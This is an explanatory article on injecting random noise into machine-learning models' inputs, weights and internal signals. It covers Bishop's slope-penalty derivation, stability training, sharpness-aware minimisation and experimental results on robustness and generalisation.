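# Random Noise in Training and Testing Machine-Learning Models, and What It Reveals About Their Instability

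## What does it mean to add noise to a machine-learning model?

Adding noise to a machine-learning model means adding random numbers to its input data, the answers it learns from, the numbers stored inside it, or the signals that pass between its parts. Engineers have done this to neural networks since around 1990. They do it during training, usually hoping the finished model will make fewer errors on new data, and after training, to measure how much its answers change when its inputs or inner workings change slightly.

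### Models, losses and data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as a predicted temperature or a score for each of ten kinds of object. In a neural network, the weights are arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the total, and sends the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are the network's internal signals.

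Training sets the weights. Engineers collect a training set of N examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and choose a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's output f(x) moves away from y. For numerical predictions, the usual loss is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². A training algorithm then changes the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss over the N examples.

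A flexible enough model can reach a low training loss by reproducing every answer in the training set, including measurement errors, and still do badly on other examples. This is called overfitting. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and judge the model on this test data. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test data without added noise.

Adding noise is one of many forms of regularisation, which means any change to training that favours simpler or smoother models, usually to reduce error on new data. None of them is sure to help. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) compared nine regularisation techniques, including noise on the weights, on ten datasets and found that regularisation made the results worse in many cases.

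### How large is the noise?

Most of the noise in this field is Gaussian. The random numbers follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, which is called the noise level. About two thirds of the numbers fall between −σ and σ. To add noise of level 0.1 to an image, a program draws a separate random number for each pixel value, using σ = 0.1, and adds it to that value.

The effect of a given noise level depends on the scale of the data. Noise with a σ of 0.1 adds visible grain to an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, but is negligible for an air pressure in pascals. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, therefore multiply σ by the standard deviation of each input feature. They add no noise to categories such as gender, since a small change to a category makes no sense, and they round the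 noisy values of features that take only whole numbers.

The total size of the noise depends on how many values receive it. Write the noise on n inputs as a list ε₁, …, εₙ. Its length, in the ordinary geometric sense, is the square root of ε₁² + … + εₙ². Each squared term averages σ², so the sum averages nσ², and the typical length is

σ√n.

In high dimensions, the length stays close to this value. Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that for σ = 1 the average length is within 1/√n of √n, and the variance of the length is at most 2 for every n. In simulations with 100 random points, the average length was 10.10 for n = 100 and 1,000.03 for n = 1,000,000, with a variance of about a half in both cases, a negligible spread for a length of about 1,000.

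Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give figures for noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. On three input values, the noise has a typical length of about 0.17. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. An image from it therefore has n = 3,072 input values, and the noise has a typical length of about 5.54.

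The noise spreads that length over thousands of directions. A companion result in Wegner's notes shows that along any one direction chosen in advance, such as "make the top left corner redder", the noise typically moves the image by only σ, whatever n is. So noise with a total length of 5.54 moves the image about 0.1 along any given direction. An adversarial perturbation, a small change that someone chooses to cause the model to make a mistake, can put its whole length into the one direction that does harm.

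Adding random noise to a photograph also usually moves it away from anything a camera would record. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) point out in *Staying on the Manifold* that Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to such a sheet. A noisy photograph of a dog looks like the same photograph with grain on it, and practically never like a photograph of the dog a moment later.

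### Where the noise goes in, and when

Adding noise to the inputs is the simplest case, at least when the inputs are numbers. Text is harder because words aren't numbers. But language models first turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and noise can be added to that. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives the example of NEFTune, which adds random numbers to the embeddings during training so that the model follows instructions better. Another method, SmoothLLM, changes individual characters in the prompt rather than the embeddings.

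When the loss is the squared error, adding random noise to the labels, the correct answers in the training set, doesn't change which weights minimise the average loss. If each answer y receives a fresh random number ε with mean zero and variance σ² every time it comes up, the average loss for a prediction f(x) becomes (f(x) − y)² + σ², and σ² is the same for every choice of weights. Opperman and colleagues also list label smoothing under noise injection. Label smoothing replaces the single label "cat" with a high probability of "cat" and small probabilities of everything else, and in its basic form it involves no random draw.

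Weight noise adds random values to a model's learned weights. Researchers can also add noise to the weight updates during training, or to the model's internal signals. The best-known noise on internal signals is dropout, which temporarily switches off a random selection of units for each batch of training examples.

The effect of noise depends on where it is added, even within a single unit. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) describes tests on trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, with noise added just before or just after the activation function. Accuracy fell much less when the noise was added before. The paper attributes this to the activation function filtering the noise. A function that levels off at its ends, for example, turns a large change in input there into a small change in output.

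Adding noise in different places can also reveal different things about the same network. *APEX* (2026) reports tests on networks already trained on data with varying shares of random labels. When Gaussian noise was added to the internal signals, the test score fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. Adding noise to the inputs or the weights produced no consistent trend.

When noise is added matters at least as much as where. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes the usual training procedure, in which each example receives a new random vector every time it is used. Because the network never receives exactly the same input twice, it has trouble fitting any single point precisely, and its weights settle at values that keep the loss low across a small region around each example. Some engineers also vary the noise level. Ford and colleagues,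 for example, drew σ at random between zero and a fixed maximum before drawing the noise.

In testing, unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, a contrast Levene and Harris make explicit. They take a trained network, add noise to the test inputs and record the error at each noise level σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. Plotting error against σ gives a noise curve. Because the weights are fixed, the curve measures the model as it stands. A good curve should be read alongside the training history, because a network that does well under Gaussian noise may have been trained on it.

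Some systems add noise to a finished model as part of normal operation. Randomised smoothing, for instance, adds Gaussian noise to the inputs so that the prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Slope and curvature in a model with one weight

A model can be as simple as f(x) = 3x, which has a single weight of 3. For the input x = 2, it outputs 6. If the correct answer is also 6, its squared error is zero.

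If we add noise ε to the input, the output becomes 3(2 + ε) = 6 + 3ε. The factor 3 is the slope of the output with respect to the input, so noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 typically changes the output by 0.3. A model with many inputs and outputs has one slope for each input-output pair, and the table of these slopes is called the Jacobian. For a classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the Jacobian has 30,720 entries.

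The loss, however, becomes (3ε)² = 9ε², which averages 9σ², or 0.09 for σ = 0.1. This average depends on the curvature of the loss, its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. As a function of the input, the loss is (3x − 6)², and its second derivative is 18. The average rise is half the second derivative times σ², or ½ × 18 × σ² = 9σ². The slope of the loss does not affect the average because its contributions from positive and negative draws of ε cancel.

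The model's sensitivity depends on which number receives the noise, so adding noise to the weight gives a different figure. If the weight becomes 3 + δ, the output is 6 + 2δ and the loss is 4δ². The curvature with respect to the weight is therefore 8, and the average rise in loss is 4σ².

For a network with n inputs, the second derivatives form a table too, the Hessian. Jacobsen and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for small Gaussian noise on the inputs:

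average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) × (sum of the n curvatures, one per input).

The rule ignores higher-order terms, so it fails once σ is large. It also uses only the sum of the curvatures, so it misses how they are distributed across inputs. Suppose two models each have 3,072 inputs and are at a point where the loss is flat to first order. In the first model, every input has curvature 1. In the second, one input has curvature 3,072 and the rest have none. Noise at σ = 0.1 raises the average loss by 15.4 in both models. But a step of length 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss most adds only 0.005 in the first model, compared with 15.4 in the second.

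### Stability, robustness and fragility

Stability is how little a model's output changes under a stated disturbance, whether or not the output is correct. Robustness is how well the model keeps its accuracy under that disturbance. Writers on this subject use both words loosely. Levene and Harris, for example, describe robustness as a kind of stability.

Levene and Harris use two formulas to measure the effect of adding noise ε to an input x. The first, (y − f(x + ε))² averaged over the test set, is the mean squared difference between the model's noisy answer and the truth. The second averages (f(x) − f(x + ε))², which compares the noisy answer with the model's own answer without noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without noise can do well on the second measure and badly on the first.

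A program that answers "7" for every image of a handwritten digit is useless, but it is perfectly stable because noise never changes its output. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, its accuracy is 10% at every noise level, so its noise curve is flat. Levene and Harris say that measuring robustness makes no sense for a model that fits its data badly. Before adding noise to their own digit reader, they checked its accuracy on clean images, which was 97.9%. Readers can learn very little from a noise curve without knowing the model's clean accuracy.

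A model is fragile if it tends to fail badly under disturbances that look small. Ford and colleagues' error set, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong, helps distinguish two kinds of fragility. A model is fragile on average if adding random noise to a photograph has a high probability of producing an input in the error set. It is fragile in the worst case if the photograph is very close to any point in the error set, even if random noise almost never produces that point.

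People also call a thing fragile when the harm to it grows faster than the disturbance that causes it. The one-weight model above is fragile in this sense, since doubling σ quadruples its average loss. So is any smooth model that starts from a correct answer, as long as the noise is small and the loss is the squared error. Such growth on its own is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with a model.

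### Randomness that nobody added

Models vary even when nobody deliberately adds noise. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a shuffled order, so two runs of the same program produce different models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

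Hardware adds variation after training. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests a graphics processor (GPU) handles together in a batch. Conde and colleagues gave six image generators the same prompt and random seed, once alone and once within a batch. None of Emu3.5's 100 images matched across the two runs, and the average similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. HiDream-O1 was unaffected at two of the three numerical precisions they tried. Most of the changed images were as good as the originals.

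Reruns with the same batch and setup matched to the last bit, so none of this was strictly random. It only looks random to a user who cannot see the batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* makes the same point about language models, whose answers vary for the user even though each individual computation is deterministic. A passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. The effect can grow as a model writes. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in the first few words can lead a reasoning model to produce a different chain of thought and can change its accuracy.

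An engineer who adds noise deliberately knows its distribution, sets its standard deviation σ, and can repeat the same draw. None of this is true of incidental variation, which can also distort the results of a noise test. If a model's answers already differ between two runs at σ = 0, some of the change at σ = 0.1 does not come from the added noise, and only control runs without noise can show how much.

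### Early work

Jocelyn Sietsma and Robert Dow showed experimentally in 1991 that training with noisy inputs can improve a network's performance on new data. Kiyotoshi Matsuoka published a mathematical explanation in 1992, but it contained a mistake. *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994) records an objection to an assumption in his formula for the network's sensitivity, and Matsuoka's agreement that the objection was correct. Bishop, who traced an error in the 1992 analysis to its handling of second-order terms, proved in 1995 that for small σ, training on noisy inputs amounts to adding a penalty on the network's slopes. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) compared noise on the inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes, using one regression problem and one classification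 problem. Input noise helped with both, weight noise helped only with classification, and the other kinds had almost no effect. By 1999 the method was in textbooks, and *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) stated its underlying assumption that slightly different inputs should give approximately the same output.

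## Why does training on noisy inputs make a model smoother?

Suppose a model receives the same photograph of a dog a thousand times during training, with fresh noise each time, and the correct answer is always "dog". If the output changes sharply as the pixels change, the model will be wrong on some of those copies. The average loss is lower when the output hardly changes near the photograph, so training favours weights that make the model smooth there.

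In Bishop's 1995 result, the slope penalty for small noise equals σ² times the sum of the model's squared slopes.

### Bishop's derivation

Take a model with one input and one output. If noise ε shifts the input slightly, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from the old one:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε f′(x) + ½ε² f″(x).

Here f′ is the slope of the output and f″ is its second derivative. Subtracting the correct answer y, squaring, and keeping terms up to ε² gives the loss on the noisy input:

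(f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + 2ε(f(x) − y)f′(x) + ε²[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)f″(x)].

The next step is to average over the noise. Since ε averages zero, the middle term disappears. Since ε² averages σ², the rest becomes

average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²f′(x)² + σ²(f(x) − y)f″(x).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second is a penalty on the slope, which quadruples when the slope doubles. For the model f(x) = 3x at a point where its answer is correct, the penalty is 9σ², as found earlier. With many inputs and outputs, f′(x)² becomes the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian if the noise on each input is independent.

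The third term is awkward because it can be negative. If the output is slightly below y and the function bends upwards very sharply at that point, the term can take any negative value, however large. An engineer therefore could not use the formula as a training loss. (Bishop's printed version also has a stray factor of ½ in this term, which Jacobsen and colleagues repeat.)

Bishop's way round this is to look only at the best fit. Real data often contain several different answers for the same input, because measurements have errors. Call their average ȳ(x). Without added noise, the output that minimises the squared error is exactly ȳ(x). Adding a little noise moves the best output away from ȳ(x) by an amount proportional to σ². At the best fit, then, the average of f(x) − y is of order σ², and the third term, which multiplies it by another σ², is of order σ⁴. For σ = 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and σ⁴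 is 0.0001. Individual errors can be large, as long as they average out at each input. Dropping the third term leaves

average loss ≈ ordinary loss + σ² × (sum of squared Jacobian entries).

Penalties on squared derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisation, hence the title of Bishop's paper.

The argument holds only if the noise is small, because it discards higher powers of ε. The model must also be flexible enough, and the data ample enough, for the best fit to come close to ȳ(x). Finally, the correct answer must stay the same when the input moves.

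Bishop gives a similar result for classifiers that output a probability p and are trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Here the penalty is the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). This is equivalent to p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the raw score that the classifier converts to p. Because p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, noise flattens the score most where the classifier is undecided.

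In *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) extend the derivation to any sufficiently smooth loss. They drop the second-derivative term when either the model is nearly linear over the range of the noise or its predictions are nearly correct. They expect the approximation to be most accurate late in training, when the predictions are closest to correct.

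Bishop points out that engineers could skip the noise and either add the slope penalty to the loss directly or train normally and then correct the weights with a formula. Adding noise is much easier to program, though, and the derivation is still used to explain what the noise does. *Learning Spin Hamiltonians from Interacting Magnon Spectra* (2026), for example, applies the derivation to a network that estimates a magnetic material's physical parameters from its spectrum.

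### A straight line with noisy inputs

A model with one weight shows both the benefit and the cost. Let the correct answer be y = 2x, let the inputs have a mean square of 1, and let the model be f(x) = wx. On a noisy input, the error is w(x + ε) − 2x, which equals (w − 2)x + wε. The noise is independent of x, so the average squared error is

(w − 2)² + σ²w².

This is exact for any σ, since a straight line has no second derivative. The minimum is at w = 2/(1 + σ²). For σ = 0.5, that gives 2/1.25 = 1.6.

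Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, fits clean data but adds a penalty λw² to the loss, where λ is a number the analyst chooses. With λ = σ² = 0.25, it minimises the same expression, so it also gives a slope of 1.6.

The lower slope makes the model steadier. Input noise of σ = 0.5 typically moves its output by 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the true slope of 2. But the lower slope also biases the model. For x = 1 it outputs 1.6 when the answer is 2, and its mean squared error on clean data is 0.16 instead of zero. On test inputs with noise of σ = 0.5, its error is 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the model trained without noise. The two models have equal error at a test noise of σ = 1/3, and below that the model trained without noise is better.

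Noise can improve results on clean data because engineers don't know the true slope. They estimate it from a limited training set with errors in it, and a different training set would have given a different estimate. Noise of 0.5 shrinks the estimate by a fifth, which also shrinks this variation. In the example, this improves results on clean data if the estimated slope varies between training sets with a standard deviation above about 0.67. For noise of 0.1, which shrinks the slope by only 1%, a standard deviation of 0.14 is enough. Noise therefore helps most when data are scarce or unreliable, and engineers have to tune its level.

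The same arithmetic works for many inputs. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes the change as adding the noise variance σ² to the variance of every input and leaving the labels unchanged. If the inputs are uncorrelated, an input with variance s keeps a fraction s/(s + σ²) of its weight. With σ = 0.5, an input with variance 4 keeps 94% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 4%. Noise flattens the model most in directions where the data hardly vary, which are also where the data give the least evidence about the slope.

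All this assumes an average over many draws of the noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. In this network, adding noise becomes equivalent to weighted ridge regression as the number of noisy copies of the data goes to infinity. With only a few fixed copies, a flexible model can fit the noise.

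### Curved functions

For curves, training with noise matches a slope penalty less closely than Bishop's paper suggests. Suppose the correct answer is a wave, y = sin x, and the inputs are spread evenly over whole periods. Training a flexible model with noise keeps the wave's shape but reduces its height to e^(−σ²/2), or 0.88 for σ = 0.5. Minimising the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared slope reduces the height to 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.80. For small σ, the slope penalty lowers the height by about twice as much as the noise does.

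The difference comes from the second-derivative term. Bishop showed that its value is negligible at the best fit, but it changes quickly enough away from that fit to shift the minimum. If we keep the term, the predicted height is 1 − σ²/2 = 0.875, close to the exact answer. Jacobsen and colleagues mention later work which concluded that the neglected term can greatly affect the geometry of the loss. I would therefore trust Bishop's formula for the direction of the effect, but only roughly for its size.

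### Does it work in real networks?

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measured the smoothing in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after a series of actions. They trained models for four simulated control tasks, without noise and at eight noise levels up to σ = 0.08. Then they added noise of σ = 0.08 to the input images and recorded how far each model's predictions moved over the next eight steps. The predictions of models trained at the highest noise level moved only 2% to 9% as far as those of models trained without noise.

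The smoothest model wasn't always the best. On a task called Cube, training with noise of 0.03 raised the planner's success rate on noisy images from 43.1% to a peak of 66.0%, although the predictions still moved 26% as much as those of the model trained without noise. Training with noise of 0.08 cut that movement to 4% but produced a lower success rate than noise of 0.03 did.

In a separate test in the same paper, An and colleagues removed the part of the training loss that keeps a model's internal descriptions of different scenes apart. The resulting model was the least sensitive to noise of the four they compared, because its internal descriptions of nearly all scenes were the same. But it succeeded at its task only 33% of the time on clean images, while the others succeeded at least 96% of the time.

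Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied multiplicative noise in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, multiplying each input value by 1 + κZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian random number and κ sets the strength. This noise is proportional to the value it disturbs, so a pixel with value zero receives none. In a linear model, the penalty on each squared weight is κ² times the mean square of its input. Changing an input's units therefore makes no difference, whereas with additive noise it does.

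Kolomyaki and colleagues used networks with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no second derivative, so a Taylor expansion doesn't work there. They instead averaged over the noise directly. For a network with one hidden layer, they found that the average loss is approximately the loss of a smoother network, with the corners rounded off, plus a penalty resembling the one in ridge regression.

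They then trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean photographs. In a network with a single hidden layer, noise of about κ = 0.2 improved accuracy, even though the training already included dropout and randomly cropped and flipped images. More noise steadily lowered accuracy, to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, stayed at its baseline accuracy of about 71% at κ = 0.2 and got worse with more noise. The straight-line example would lead us to expect this, because noise has less variation to remove from a model that other methods already regularise, but it still adds bias.

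The noise also made it harder to tell which photographs a network had trained on. Kolomyaki and colleagues tested an attack that tries to guess this from the network's output probabilities. A score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect. After 120 passes through the training data, the attack scored 0.782 without noise, 0.692 at κ = 0.5 and 0.543 at κ = 1.8. This fits Bishop's informal explanation that noise smears out each example and stops the network from fitting it exactly.

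### Stability training

Noise training asks one loss to do two jobs, fitting the answers and flattening the function. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, separated them. Their method feeds the network both a clean image x and a noisy copy x′, and minimises

L₀(x) + α D(f(x), f(x′)).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, computed only on the clean image. D measures the gap between the network's outputs on the two copies, and α sets the weight given to that gap.

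If D is the squared difference, its average for small noise is σ² times the sum of squared Jacobian entries. That is Bishop's penalty again, this time without the awkward second-derivative term, because the correct answer y doesn't appear in D. The engineer can also change the strength of the penalty without changing the noise. In the straight-line example, the slope becomes 2/(1 + ασ²). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it is 1.95 instead of 1.6. (Zheng and colleagues used the plain distance for image ranking, and for classification a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.)

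They turned to stability training because simply training on noisy images had hurt their results. On a task of ranking images by similarity, their network scored 7,312 (correct rankings minus incorrect ones) when trained without noise. Training on noisy images cut the score to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. With stability training, the network scored 7,368, slightly higher than without noise.

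On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, stability training barely changed accuracy on the original images (77.9% with it, 77.8% without). On heavily compressed JPEG copies, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, although the training had used only Gaussian noise. Zheng and colleagues applied the method only to the last layers and only at the end of training, to save computing time. These networks are a decade old, and the figures are useful mainly as evidence that a network can become more stable without losing clean accuracy.

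### Choosing the direction of the noise

Ordinary Gaussian noise penalises slopes equally in all directions. This is wasteful if the disturbances that matter lie in only a few directions, and harmful if the model needs a steep slope in one of the others.

Ballyk and colleagues worked with magnetic recordings of brain activity from one person imagining the digits 0 to 9. They isolated the unwanted signals that heartbeats and eye movements add to such recordings, rescaled them and mixed them back into the training data in new combinations. In their version of Bishop's formula, the penalty applies mainly to the model's slope along the directions in which these signals vary.

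Given averages of ten recordings, a convolutional network identified 73.0% of the digits without added noise, 74.7% with white noise and 76.3% with the realistic noise. A simpler network identified 54.2% without added noise, 57.8% with white noise and 57.4% with realistic noise. With standard errors of one to two percentage points, these results are at best weak evidence that realistic noise helps more than white noise. Without averaging, neither kind of noise made much difference.

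Jacobsen and colleagues instead kept the noise on the surface where the data lie. One of their test surfaces is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Two points on neighbouring layers are close together in space but far apart along the sheet, and their correct answers may be quite different. Ordinary noise can push a point off its layer and towards the next one.

They tried three remedies. The simplest removes the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the surface, and they show that this penalises only the slope along the surface. But a straight step still takes the point off a curved surface, so the second method moves it along the shortest path on the surface. The third takes many small random steps on the surface, a process called Brownian motion.

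Each network trained on 200 points from the roll. Relative to training without noise, the test errors were:

| Noise | Error on the Swiss roll |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 1.00 |
| Perpendicular part removed | 0.62 |
| Shortest path on the surface | 0.47 |
| Brownian motion on the surface | 0.46 |

Simpler shapes showed little or no benefit. On a sphere, ordinary noise had the lowest error, at 0.91, and on a thin ring every kind of noise did worse than no noise, though most of these differences were within the uncertainty of five runs. The method also needs a description of the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues had exact formulas for their surfaces, which were all in three dimensions. Nobody has such a formula for the set of all natural photographs, so an engineer would first have to learn an approximate surface from the data, and computing paths along it takes more computation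 as the number of dimensions grows.

### When the equivalence fails

Bishop's formula becomes inaccurate when the noise is large. For the sine wave at σ = 2, noise training leaves a height of 0.14 and the slope penalty leaves 0.20, so the noise flattens the wave more than the penalty does, whereas at low noise it flattens the wave less. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) finds that a Jacobian-based estimate of a network's response to noise has an error of order σ⁴. When σ doubles, the estimate grows fourfold, but the error can grow sixteenfold. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) works out the higher-order terms that Bishop left out and studies the effect of also penalising the model's second derivatives in the training loss.

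Large noise also makes the training data less like the clean data on which the model will be tested. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) analyses this trade-off in a simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Stronger noise helps by making the result depend less on any single example, but it also widens the mismatch between training and test data, so the best noise level balances these two effects.

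Noise can also change an input's correct answer by moving it across a real class boundary, and smoothing the model across that boundary is an error. For example, two classes might have their examples at x = 0 and x = 1, with the true boundary halfway between them. Noise of σ = 0.1 almost never carries an example across the boundary, but noise of σ = 0.5 does so about 16% of the time, and each time the model trains on a wrong label.

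Training on noisy inputs smooths a model because the target stays fixed while the input changes. In some tasks, though, the target should change with the input. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, usually after compressing it. *NAE* (2026) shows that if the noisy input is also the target, training drives the Jacobian towards the identity, meaning that the output changes exactly as much as the input does. Likewise, in the straight-line example, if the label for a noisy input is 2(x + ε) instead of 2x, the average loss is (w − 2)²(1 + σ²), and the best slope is 2 however strong the noise is.

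The last problem is too little data. For a perfectly flexible model trained with squared loss, the best output at any point is an average of the training answers, weighted by how likely the noise is to move each example to that point. Suppose there are two examples, with answer 0 at x = 0 and answer 1 at x = 1. The best function is an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1/(4σ²) at the midpoint. With σ = 0.5, the steepest slope is 1, the same as for a straight line through the two points. With σ = 0.1, the curve is almost perfectly flat around both examples, as Bishop's penalty requires, but it climbs between them with a slope of 25 at the midpoint.

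## What does noise inside the network do during training?

Bishop's result concerns noise on the inputs. Adding noise to the weights during training favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly, and dropout acts roughly like a penalty on large weights.

To train with weight noise, a program adds a new random number to each weight at every step. It works out which change would lower the loss at these noisy weights, then applies that change to the original weights and discards the random numbers, so the finished model contains no noise.

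### Weight noise and flat minima

Small noise on the weights raises the average loss by the same rule as small noise on the inputs. If L(w) is the training loss of a model with weights w, then

average loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures, one per weight).

When σ = 0.1, the factor σ²/2 is 0.005, so the noise adds 0.5 to the average loss at a sharp minimum with a summed curvature of 100, and 0.02 at a flat one with a summed curvature of 4. Suppose the training loss without noise is 0.1 at the sharp minimum and 0.2 at the flat one. Ordinary training then favours the sharp minimum, but the noise raises the average losses to 0.6 and 0.22, so training with noise favours the flat one. The flat minimum has the lower average loss once σ exceeds about 0.046.

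The formula is accurate in real networks if the noise is small. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of fine-tuned networks and averaged the rise in loss over 100 draws. The average differed by less than 3% from the formula's prediction, σ²/2 times the summed curvature.

Plain weight noise still did little for accuracy in their experiments, and the reason lies in the training steps. A step uses the slope of the loss at the noisy weights. For a single weight w that the noise shifts by δ, this slope is roughly

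L′(w) + δL″(w) + ½δ²L‴(w).

The last term steers training towards flatter regions, and its size is of order σ². The middle term averages to zero over many draws, but on any single step it is of order σ, which is much larger, so it can outweigh the last term. Zhang and colleagues cancel the middle term by averaging the slopes at w + δ and w − δ. They also average over several draws. This takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training.

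An image classifier was fine-tuned on three small datasets. On photographs of aircraft, test accuracy was 59.8% without noise, 60.4% with plain weight noise and 62.3% with the two-sided version. On images of diseased retinas, the figures were 61.7%, 62.3% and 66.6%, in the same order. The gains from plain weight noise were about the size of the variation between runs.

### Simple noise against elaborate noise

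In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from plain weight noise. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and averaged the test error over five random starts. They compared noise of the same strength on every weight with three schemes that adjust the strength for each weight based on recent gradients.

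Without noise, the network got 69.9% of the test images wrong. Uniform noise cut the error to 62.4%. More elaborate schemes did little or no better, with errors from 62.1% to 64.6%. Averaging over more noise draws per step didn't help either. In a separate comparison, the error was 61.9% with one draw and 62.6% with 128.

Drawing separate weight noise for each example did lower the error, from 65.1% with noise shared across a batch to 62.4%, with each method at its best noise level. Programs usually share the noise because computing with separate noisy weights for each example would be slow. Leblanc and colleagues instead add noise directly to each unit's total. This is equivalent because Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a unit's weights changes its total by a Gaussian random number, whose standard deviation is σ times the Euclidean norm of the unit's input vector.

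The large gain comes from a weak starting point, a network with an error of 69.9%. On two text classification tasks, where the errors without noise were 8.4% and 11.1%, no scheme lowered the error by more than 0.11 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that elaborate noise isn't worth the trouble, but weaker evidence that weight noise will help a strong model.

### The average neighbour and the worst neighbour

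Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the average over nearby weights with a maximum. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) gives the quantity that SAM tries to minimise as

the largest value of L(w + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ,

where the engineer chooses the radius ρ. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) writes this step as

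ε = ρ × (gradient of the loss) / (length of the gradient).

The program then computes a second gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original weights.

Weight noise penalises the sum of the curvatures, whereas SAM, according to theoretical work that Zhang and colleagues cite, penalises the largest curvature. The two penalties can rank minima in opposite orders. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 0.1 in each of 1,000 weight directions, for a total of 100, and another has a curvature of 4 in one direction and zero in the rest. Noise of σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the first minimum and 0.02 at the second. The worst step of length 0.1 raises it by 0.0005 at the first and 0.02 at the second.

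In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on models that must work with noisy weights. Some low-power analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and the stored values are never exact. Engineers who train models for such chips usually match the training noise to the noise they expect on the chip, but Jacobson and colleagues found that training with more noise than that works better.

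They used CIFAR-100 again, but with ResNet-18, a much stronger network, and scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter. A network trained without noise scored 47.1% with noise of σ = 0.07 on its finished weights. Training with the same level of noise raised the score to 59.4%, and training with σ = 0.08 raised it to 61.4%. At all four test noise levels, the best training noise was stronger than the test noise.

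They explain this with an upper limit on the loss that a noisy model can have on new data. One part of the limit is the training loss under noise, which rises with the training σ. The other part depends on the squared size of the weights divided by σ², and it falls as σ rises. Extra noise lowers the limit if the second part falls faster than the first rises. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss, but the theory fits a further experiment on another image set, in which the network trained with the most noise had the highest training loss under noise but also the best test accuracy under noise.

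The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent at its best setting. "Ramped" means the strength of the noise or of the SAM step started at zero and grew with the square of training time.

| Test noise σ | Ordinary training | Random noise | SAM | Ramped noise | Ramped SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
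| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

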